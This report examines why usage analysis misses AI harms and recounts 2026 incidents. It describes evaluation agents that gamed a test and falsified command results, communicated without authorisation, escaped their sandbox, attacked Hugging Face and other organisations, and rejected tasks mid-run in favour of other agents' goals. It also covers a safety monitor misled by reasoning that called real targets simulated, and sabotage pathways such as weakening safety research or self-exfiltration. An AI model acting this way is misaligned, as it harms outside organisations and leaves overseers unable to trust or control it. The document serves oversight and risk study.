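The premise that labels depend only on users' aims is not strictly true of Clio, because its summariser also reads the assistant's replies. What the model does can therefore affect the label. If *R* stands for everything the model wrote and did, the inequality becomes *I*(*W*; *L*) ≤ *I*(*W*; (*A*, *R*)). The right-hand side may be large, because *R* includes the deleted tests.

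But the inequality sets only an upper limit on how much of the available information reaches the labels. The actual amount depends on what the analyst asks. Clio's standard prompt instructs the summariser to describe the user's request and avoid mentioning Claude or the chatbot. The resulting sentence would probably describe a request to fix a bug and leave out the deleted test. OpenAI's intent classifier fits the premise better because it does not receive the reply to the message it labels.

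The argument about intent does not apply to all usage analysis, because the same tools can examine the model's behavior. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. Although a screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, the study found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

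Analysts should still consider intent. Suppose half of an agent's users ask it to edit their files and half ask it only to review them. A well-behaved agent edits files for the first group and only reviews them for the second. A perverse agent does the reverse. In both cases, half of the requests are for edits and half of the runs contain edits, so these proportions don't distinguish the two agents, but comparing each run with its request does. Real agents are seldom this perverse, but whether an action is objectionable often depends on what the user asked for.

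### Users who notice that something is wrong

Some hazards do change what users ask for. A programmer who discovers that a test has disappeared may ask the agent to restore it. If such requests rose from 1% of conversations to 1.1%, a sample of a million conversations would contain about 11,000 of them instead of 10,000. Chance alone would typically move that count by only about 100, so an analyst who had only intent labels would easily notice the rise.

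Growing dependence might also show up in requests if people began asking for help with smaller and smaller decisions. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked the assistant what to say in romantic messages, sent its text with few or no changes, and immediately came back for the next instruction.

These signs appear only if users notice the harm or change their habits. Users have no reason to ask for anything different at the time if they cannot see a fault or it surfaces months later. Their feedback may even be misleading. In Claude.ai's feedback data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. These ratings would have reassured a developer that relied on user dissatisfaction to detect harm.

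A change in requests can also have an innocent cause. More people might ask an agent to repair its work because the agent has become worse, because beginners have started to use it, or because experienced users now trust it with harder projects. An analyst could see the change in the labels but would have to look elsewhere for the reason.

Labels can still help analysts decide where to look. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of the conversations. A safety team with limited time could reasonably start with relationships. But the researchers found this difference by examining how the assistant and the user behaved. Counting requests for relationship advice would not show whether the advice was good or bad.

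Labels that depend only on users' aims cannot, by themselves, reveal a hazard that leaves those aims unchanged. This conclusion is narrower than the original one, but adding labels or making them more accurate would not change it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot fully capture intent, because a user may disguise a purpose or spread a harmful project across several models. Better inference of intent would help catch that user, but it would not reveal the harm to the programmer whose test was deleted, because the programmer's stated purpose was genuine.

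### More data or different data

Analysts who ask what the model did avoid this argument, but they face four other obstacles. The harmful activity may be missing from the records they examine. They may judge each conversation alone, even when the harm comes from many combined. They may not know what would have happened without the system. And the outcome may occur outside the transcripts.

Analysing more conversations would reduce only the first of the four obstacles, and only in part, because the first is partly a statistical problem and the others are identification problems. Economists have used this distinction since the 1940s. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) explains that statistical problems shrink as a sample grows, whereas identification problems would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Solving an identification problem takes stronger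 assumptions or a different kind of data.

### Rare events

Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation per million, and an analyst examines a random sample of one million. The chance that the analyst would see no harmful conversations is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%. Cutting that chance to 5% would take a sample of three million.

By the same calculation, an analyst who finds no cases in a sample of one million conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per million. If the true rate were higher than that, the sample would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". If an event does not occur in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. There could therefore still be roughly 3,000 cases in a billion conversations, though this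 is an upper limit and the true number may be zero.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions matter for AI. If a classifier misses half of the harmful conversations, the upper limit doubles to 6,000 in a billion. Clio's general sample of one million conversations covered only 17 to 24 October 2024, so it could not include a problem that arose in November.

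The limit is also much higher for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, in a discussion of drug safety, that the rule applies within subgroups. If teenagers make up 1% of a million sampled conversations, finding no cases among their 10,000 conversations still allows a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit for users as a whole.

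A larger sample solves this part of the problem. A developer could even examine nearly every conversation it stores. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, running Clio on a billion conversations would cost about $488,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which 99% of residents report no burglaries. If the residents are truthful, that is much better evidence that the city has no burglaries than the same report from 10% of them.

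Even with enough money, the results would be hard to interpret. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is of little use for rare but serious ones. If an agent deleted tests in a thousand unrelated projects, Clio's standard question would probably spread those cases across clusters about web design, accounting and games. Asking directly about deleted tests would avoid this but create false alarms. If one conversation in a million involved deleted tests, a billion conversations would contain 1,000 real cases. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would add about a million false ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be genuine.

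### Records that nobody examines

No sample, however large, includes conversations that the developer did not keep or has agreed not to read. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows how to work out what the available data still imply. Suppose analysts can examine 80% of conversations and find harm in exactly 0.1% of them. The overall rate is then

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × *u*

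where *u* is the unknown rate in the other 20%. If *u* is zero, the overall rate is 0.08%. If every unexamined conversation is harmful, it is 20.08%. Examining more of the accessible conversations would make the 0.1% more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

Nobody would expect every unexamined conversation to be harmful, but narrowing the range requires justification from outside the data. Researchers often assume that missing cases resemble observed ones, which here would give an overall rate of 0.1%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible when researchers only observe a population. It looks especially doubtful for AI usage, because the published Clio results covered only consumer chats. A company that lets agents run unattended overnight may encounter quite different failures from a person chatting on a phone.

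Records from one developer are also a poor guide to another developer's models. Tamkin and colleagues caution that patterns on Claude.ai may not hold for other systems, which have different abilities and users. To study those systems, an analyst would need records from the other companies rather than more Claude conversations.

### Conversations judged one at a time

Asking a chatbot whether to send a particular text message is not worrying. Sharma and colleagues' scale counts occasional questions of this kind as a mild sign that a user is handing over decisions. A user who asks the same question every evening for a year may have a problem, but each transcript would still look mild.

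Because of privacy restrictions, the researchers could study only single transcripts, although they expected repeated instances to compound. If they found 1,000 mild conversations, these might have come from 1,000 people who each had one or from ten people who each had a hundred, and the ratings would be identical in either case. A sample of a million conversations would leave the same ambiguity if it were rated the same way and didn't record which user each conversation came from.

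Analysts could resolve it by linking conversations from the same account. Developers already hold the necessary information, as Anthropic's safety runs of Clio show. But linked histories reveal much more about a person than isolated transcripts do. They are also incomplete, because a person who divides their questions among three companies' chatbots will look like a light user to each company.

Analysts need to compare different users' results to detect harms that consist in similarity between people. Clio compares conversations when it forms clusters, but by default it compares the requests rather than the responses. A cluster of 10,000 requests for help with a wedding speech does not show whether the users received 10,000 different speeches or minor variations on one.

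### No comparison with life without the system

Suppose a developer surveys a chatbot's users and finds that 30% of them avoid making important decisions alone. The chatbot may have caused this, or it may attract people who were already indecisive. To measure its effect, the developer would need to know how many of the surveyed users would avoid making such decisions alone if they had never used it.

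Without further assumptions, that figure could be anything from 0% to 100%. The chatbot might have raised the share of people who avoid decisions by 30 percentage points, or lowered it by 70. Surveying a hundred times as many users would make the 30% more precise, but it would not rule out either possibility.

Comparisons over time provide only suggestive evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new models, because the kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

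A randomised experiment deals with this obstacle by letting chance decide who gets a chatbot. The people who do not get one show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. Manski describes an ideal randomised experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out, as perhaps the only setting where researchers agree that missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Developers can easily assign two versions of a model at random and compare the transcripts to see whether one flatters people more than the other. The transcripts would not show how either version compares with having no chatbot, because people without one produce no transcripts.

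### Outcomes outside the record

Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio analyses conversations, not their effects in the world. An agent's code may fail six months after the programmer closes the session, and a letter that a chatbot drafted may end a friendship. People may never report these outcomes to the model.

Sharma and colleagues looked for cases in which users did report what happened next. They counted a distortion of belief as actual rather than potential if there were signs such as the user acting on a false belief, and a distortion of action as actual if the user expressed regret. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

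They found no actual distortion of value judgments. The rule of three would put the upper limit at 2 per million, but only if the method could detect every case. People who don't notice that their values have shifted won't regret the change or report it. The method could miss all of them, so a count of zero is very weak evidence of how many there are.

More transcripts would show more of the users who come back, but not those who stay silent. To learn about silent users, researchers would have to look outside the chat, for example by interviewing users months later or checking whether an agent's code still works. Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining Clio with user surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world impact. They also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, because its own errors or a determined adversary might hide it. Even an error-free tool with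 no adversary could not prove that an outcome outside the conversation did not happen.

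## Harm during testing and internal work, outside user traffic

A developer could examine every customer conversation and still miss much of what its models do, because much of their activity doesn't involve customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The people who set the tests meant no harm, and the records were not part of the user traffic.

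### Where models run without a customer

A model starts acting long before customers can use it. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts large numbers of tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks require tools, so the model works as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world. Developers also run evaluations to test what a model can do and how it behaves, and may repeat them thousands of times. Some evaluations run on systems built by outside testers. The company's engineers also use its models, including unreleased ones, to write and run code, and paid contractors talk to the models to provide feedback.

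For a search it reported in September 2026, Anthropic assembled about 481 million transcripts from its security testers, evaluations, training environments and other internal sources. Clio's general sample, by comparison, contained one million conversations. Usage analysis starts from customer accounts, so it leaves out these internal transcripts. It would still leave them out if it included the business and API customers missing from Clio's published results.

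People can also be less involved in testing than in user sessions. In a study of users' sessions, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. In the company's evaluations that went wrong, a single run could last 10 to 34 hours, and nobody took a turn after the initial instructions.

Those instructions came from people with a legitimate purpose. Developers ask models to attack computers in an exercise to learn how dangerous a model is before deciding which safeguards to add. Intent-based analysis works poorly in such exercises. When Anthropic later ran its cybersecurity classifiers on the transcripts of three incidents, they raised a flag within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an attack. But they would presumably flag most harmless runs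 of the same exercise too, so a flag would not distinguish the few runs that reached a real company. Anthropic does not use the classifiers in such evaluations because they flag so much.

### The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent research model that it did not intend to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

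The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service and probed the research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
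| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | A monitoring alert led staff to take the service offline and revoke credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got online again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion at the time |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | A security alert started an investigation, which found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
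| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement |

Hugging Face had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents caused the breach, but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI, which was not part of their attack on Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems. If the agents had not targeted OpenAI's infrastructure that week, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere. Hugging Face might have told OpenAI first, since its investigation had also identified OpenAI's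 systems.

All the alerts in June and July came from tools that monitored computers and networks. OpenAI also monitored models' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour after learning what had happened.

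OpenAI needed a better response to warning signs as well as more monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The responders in June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not realize the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

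### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

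The agents seem to have been motivated mainly by a desire to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still took part, while a few refused.

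The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, including about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have given a lopsided picture. After they pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first batch, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators accepted no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

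OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI. It is more believable because it is unflattering to the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete.

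METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the recorded result of at least one command while developing ways to deceive the scorer. The examples found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones, particularly because the transcripts were so long that they relied on AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers for much of the reading. An analyst who has every transcript still has to check whether the transcripts accurately record what the agents did.

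### Anthropic's three incidents, then four

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day, staff had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July. The two organisations they managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

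The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism seems fair, since the review began only after another company reported a similar failure.

The review missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search to gather the relevant transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with this incident. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, which has since agreed to carry out an independent investigation.

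Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is much better evidence than the first review provided. But the researchers already knew about the four incidents when they designed the search, so finding them again is a weak test of whether it would find an unfamiliar one. The first stage could also have excluded a run that did damage without leaving signs of internet access. The January transcript was originally missed because it was not in the set under review, so no reviewer or classifier assessed it.

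In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges a gap in its months-long effort to extend monitoring of internal coding agents: "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but mostly it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

A simple calculation shows how little a small sample would have helped. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If Anthropic had picked 1% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

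1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

A 10% sample would have raised the chance to 47%, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of almost 40%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would recognise the incident on sight. A targeted sample could have done better, because all four incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner, the company Irregular.

### Operational failure, misalignment or both

Anthropic had good reasons for its first verdict, on 30 July, that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Claude's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems it could attack. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been sealed off as intended.

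By 31 August the company was blaming both its operational security and its models' alignment. It revised its first account on 9 September, partly because of the resampling experiments described earlier. A comparison between models also suggests that alignment played a part. When researchers recreated the most serious incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three faced much the same set-up, so it cannot account for the difference.

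In this experiment, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The comparison therefore does not prove that they are safe or unsafe in real conditions.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not have been the cause this time.

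Anthropic was at first somewhat reassured that an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In its July account, the company noted that this was the most recent of the three models and that the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better. Researchers later restarted the model from several points in the transcript and found that it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

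Misalignment is easier to establish in OpenAI's case, because its agents worked around controls that were in place. OpenAI reports that they cheated for higher scores, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation and readily adopted other agents' goals. But the set-up also mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and software that accompany them in its products.

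The improperly sealed sandbox and the model's behavior both caused the harm, by the counterfactual test used earlier for the fraudster and the flawed expense-report model. Sealing the sandbox properly would have prevented the harm, and so would a model that stopped when the evidence showed its target was real. But repairing the sandbox makes only that sandbox safer, because the model would still be ready to do harm wherever it runs next.

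OpenAI's hundredfold difference also shows why customer records would have been a poor substitute for the missing evaluation records. If the product set-up suppresses a behaviour, an analyst could study ordinary conversations with the same model and find almost no sign of it. Anthropic likewise thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody instructs them to conduct a cyberattack. That is reassuring for customers, but the company can learn little from ordinary use about how its models behave in its own tests.

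### A misuse filter that was switched off

Monitoring for misuse, the hazard that developers look for most, can also have gaps. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that a classifier for dangerous biological content had not run on conversations between Claude and the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations, most of them open-ended.

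The cause was a setting for internal testing. Staff used it to stop the classifier from blocking conversations, but it also stopped the classifier from recording which ones it would have flagged. If contractors had made dangerous requests, the classifier would not have blocked the requests or logged them for review, and anyone who looked only at the number of flags would have seen no sign of misuse.

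Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan the conversations it had kept. Staff read 62 conversations that the scan had marked as high-risk, excluding authorised tests of the safeguards. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. This makes it less likely that serious harm occurred, but how much less depends on how many conversations the company had kept and how reliably the scan identified the worst ones.

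After discovering the gap, the company also retrospectively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological threats, though to no higher than low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its February 2026 Risk Report had not covered the contractor conversations, and the assessment had relied on a safeguard that was not operating for millions of conversations.

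Intent-based analysis could have worked in the contractor case, because a contractor who wanted help with a biological weapon would have had a harmful aim, and the classifier was meant to detect such requests. The contractor gap and the missed evaluations involved different hazards, but in both cases the company did not fully know where its models were running or which checks were active there.

### An inventory of model activity

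A developer can look for such gaps by keeping an inventory of every place where its models run. For each place, the inventory would record who gives the instructions, how much activity there is, what share of it a person or monitor examines, and how quickly they examine it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to sketch such an inventory.

| Where the model runs | What the developers examined before the incidents came to light | What they have changed or now require |
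|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI monitored reasoning in many major runs. Anthropic used automated reviews of its training environments | OpenAI requires monitoring of all tool-using training for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has added a classifier to higher-risk environments |
| The developer's own evaluations | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live and usually sampled the rest | OpenAI applies the same rule as for training. Anthropic uses a classifier that can block an action and end the run |
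| Evaluations on outside testers' systems | Anthropic identifies these as its largest gap | Anthropic asks testers who use pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to monitor runs live and stop any that leave the agreed scope |
| Internal engineering | OpenAI monitored most use of coding agents. Anthropic reviewed its coding agents' work after the fact | OpenAI aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. Anthropic has extended its reviews to nearly all internal use of agents |
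| Contractor conversations | Anthropic's biological classifier was off for eleven months | Anthropic has scanned the conversations it retained |

The inventory needs a percentage for each row, because words such as "many" and "most" are too vague and an overall percentage can hide low coverage in an important row. For example, a developer might examine all of its 95 million coding runs but only 1% of its 5 million evaluation runs. It could truthfully report that it examines about 95% of internal activity while examining almost none of the tests in which it asks models to behave most dangerously.

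The list also has to be complete, and staff who compile it from memory will probably omit the projects they forgot to monitor. It would be better to start with the record of requests to the models, since an agent cannot take its next step without sending one. These records could cover outside testers too. Anthropic now recommends that testers' sandboxes connect only to the model, so Anthropic's servers should receive a request at each step. Staff could compare the total number of requests with the number that monitors had examined and investigate any difference.

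Counting the conversations examined, as well as those flagged, would have exposed the contractor gap, because the count would have been zero. Developers can also test a monitor by feeding it examples it should catch. OpenAI plans similar automated probes to check regularly that its security controls are working.

Even an accurate inventory can give false comfort if it counts all examination as equal. Anthropic tested its offline monitor, built mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, and the company concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. The model's chain of thought kept describing the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permissible. When researchers removed the chain of thought and kept only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged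 about half of the actions. With the original monitor, the inventory could have shown that 100% of these evaluations were examined, even though the monitor would probably have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most.

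## Sabotage hidden in work that looks normal

The break-ins of summer 2026 left evidence at other organisations, and Hugging Face investigated the break-in on its own systems. A model that quietly does its assigned work badly may have no outside victim to report it. It harms the people who asked for the work, and they may accept the result and build on it.

### Telling sabotage from error, cheating and refusal

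A model sabotages the people it serves when it takes misaligned actions that undermine their work, oversight or decisions. An honest error can do the same damage, but it does not come from misalignment.

Reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task, is harder to distinguish from sabotage. An agent that deletes a failing test to get a passing grade leaves its user with broken code, but the damage is a by-product. The agent would have fixed the code if that had been the easiest way to pass, whereas a saboteur would do bad work even if good work were easier and earned more reward.

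A model that openly refuses a task also leaves the work undone, but the person who asked knows this and can argue or turn to someone else. Some models go further, changing or blocking the work without permission and then disclosing it. That oversteps their authority, but people can see what happened and reverse it.

Anthropic's use of the word "sabotage" has changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used it for a broad category of misaligned behaviour that becomes dangerous as models grow more capable, and contrasted it with hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) extended the term to cover a model that inadvertently alters the results of safety research. According to Mowshowitz, the August 2026 version excludes honest mistakes. The narrower meaning is clearer, but a developer still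 has to worry about inadvertent damage, because a spoiled experiment misleads people whether or not the model intended it.

### A slightly weaker result

Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less likely to lie. The researcher asks an agent to train one copy with the method and one without, ask each copy 500 questions, and report how often each one lies. Properly applied, the method would cut the rate from 20% to 10%. But the agent objects to the method and deliberately trains the first copy poorly, so the rate falls only to 17%.

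If the agent had done the work honestly, the two copies would have told about 100 and 50 lies, a difference more than four times as large as chance would typically produce. The sabotaged experiment gives 100 and 85, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researcher concludes that the method hardly works and tries another idea.

The researcher would have made the same request of an honest agent, so the request contains no information about the sabotage. The researcher's satisfaction doesn't either, because they never saw the better result. The disappointing result is very slight evidence of sabotage. If 70% of new methods disappoint in honest tests and all of them disappoint in sabotaged ones, a researcher who initially put the chance of sabotage at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 1.4 in 1,000, which is too low to prompt an investigation.

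The agent's figures are accurate, including the second copy's 85 lies, so checking them would not help either. The researcher would have to ask whether the agent had trained the copy sensibly, and even a clearly poor choice might be an honest mistake. A pattern across experiments would be stronger evidence than any single one, for instance if the agent's mistakes kept weakening safety methods but never weakened methods for making models faster.

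### How a sabotage risk assessment reasons

Even if a developer cannot recognise sabotage from results alone, it can still estimate how likely sabotage is and how much harm it might do. Anthropic's assessments start with pathways, which are routes from a model's misconduct to a later catastrophe. In the example, the pathway is that the developer discards a protection that would have worked and then builds a more dangerous model without it.

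Sabotage on such a pathway makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. In February 2026, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as half. If that likelihood were 2%, sabotage that raised it to 3% would qualify, and its expected harm would be half that of the original danger.

For each pathway, the assessors ask about the model's propensity, meaning how inclined it is to act that way. They look at how earlier models behaved, what the training rewarded and what tests before release found. They also ask whether the model is capable of it. To repeatedly weaken experiments unnoticed, for example, a model would need the skill to do subtle damage without revealing it in its actions or written reasoning. Then they consider what safeguards remain, such as monitoring and security controls, and combine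 these judgments into an overall rating.

The February report covers eight pathways. A model might hold back effort across safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It might plant weaknesses in code, or corrupt training data, to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also sabotage research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

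By August 2026, Anthropic had made the reasoning more formal. As Mowshowitz describes it, the company divides the risk on these pathways among misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. The risk from each is

*p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that this misalignment exists, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure the parts.

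The parts also depend on one another. Much of the August argument rests on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to reliably mislead the people and tools that check them. If that claim were wrong, tests could have missed misalignment and monitors could miss it too, so unknown misalignment would be more probable and safeguards would prevent less of the harm. If *p* and *u* were each ten times higher than Anthropic thought, the risk would be a hundred times higher. According to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

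### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind in October 2025, as practice for a case that its safety policy would require for more capable models. Bowman and colleagues called it a risk report because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that the company had met a standard set in advance.

| Report | Main models | Pathways | Rating | What METR had for its review |
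|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Nine | Very low, but not completely negligible | Unredacted drafts, internal documents and interviews with staff |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight | Very low but not negligible | Unredacted text, a draft internal review and answers to questions |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Eight | Low | The internal version of the report |

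The ninth pathway in the pilot was leaks that sabotage the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. It argued that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, too simple to need writing out, but considered this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues in its report.

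In February 2026, Anthropic also issued a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the rating but was more critical of the reasoning. Anthropic considered the model very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR was uncertain about that, because the model might recognise that the tests were artificial and because they had missed some milder misconduct that turned up elsewhere. METR also found little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities.

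METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Those weeks are better evidence against conspicuous failures than against quietly weakened research. They are also only reassuring if people notice incidents when they happen, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that nobody at the company noticed the January break-in by an early version of the same model until August. The break-in happened before the model's release, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but the delay in noticing it makes a few weeks without reported incidents seem like weaker evidence.

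Other assessments followed in the spring. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in June, when it had to correct the document it published with Claude Mythos 5 because the summary gave the risk as "low" and the main text as "very low".

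Two months later, Anthropic intended to raise the rating from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz replies that the overall rating could never have been "very low", because the report separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He would lean towards "medium", though he doubts that any of these words has a strict definition.

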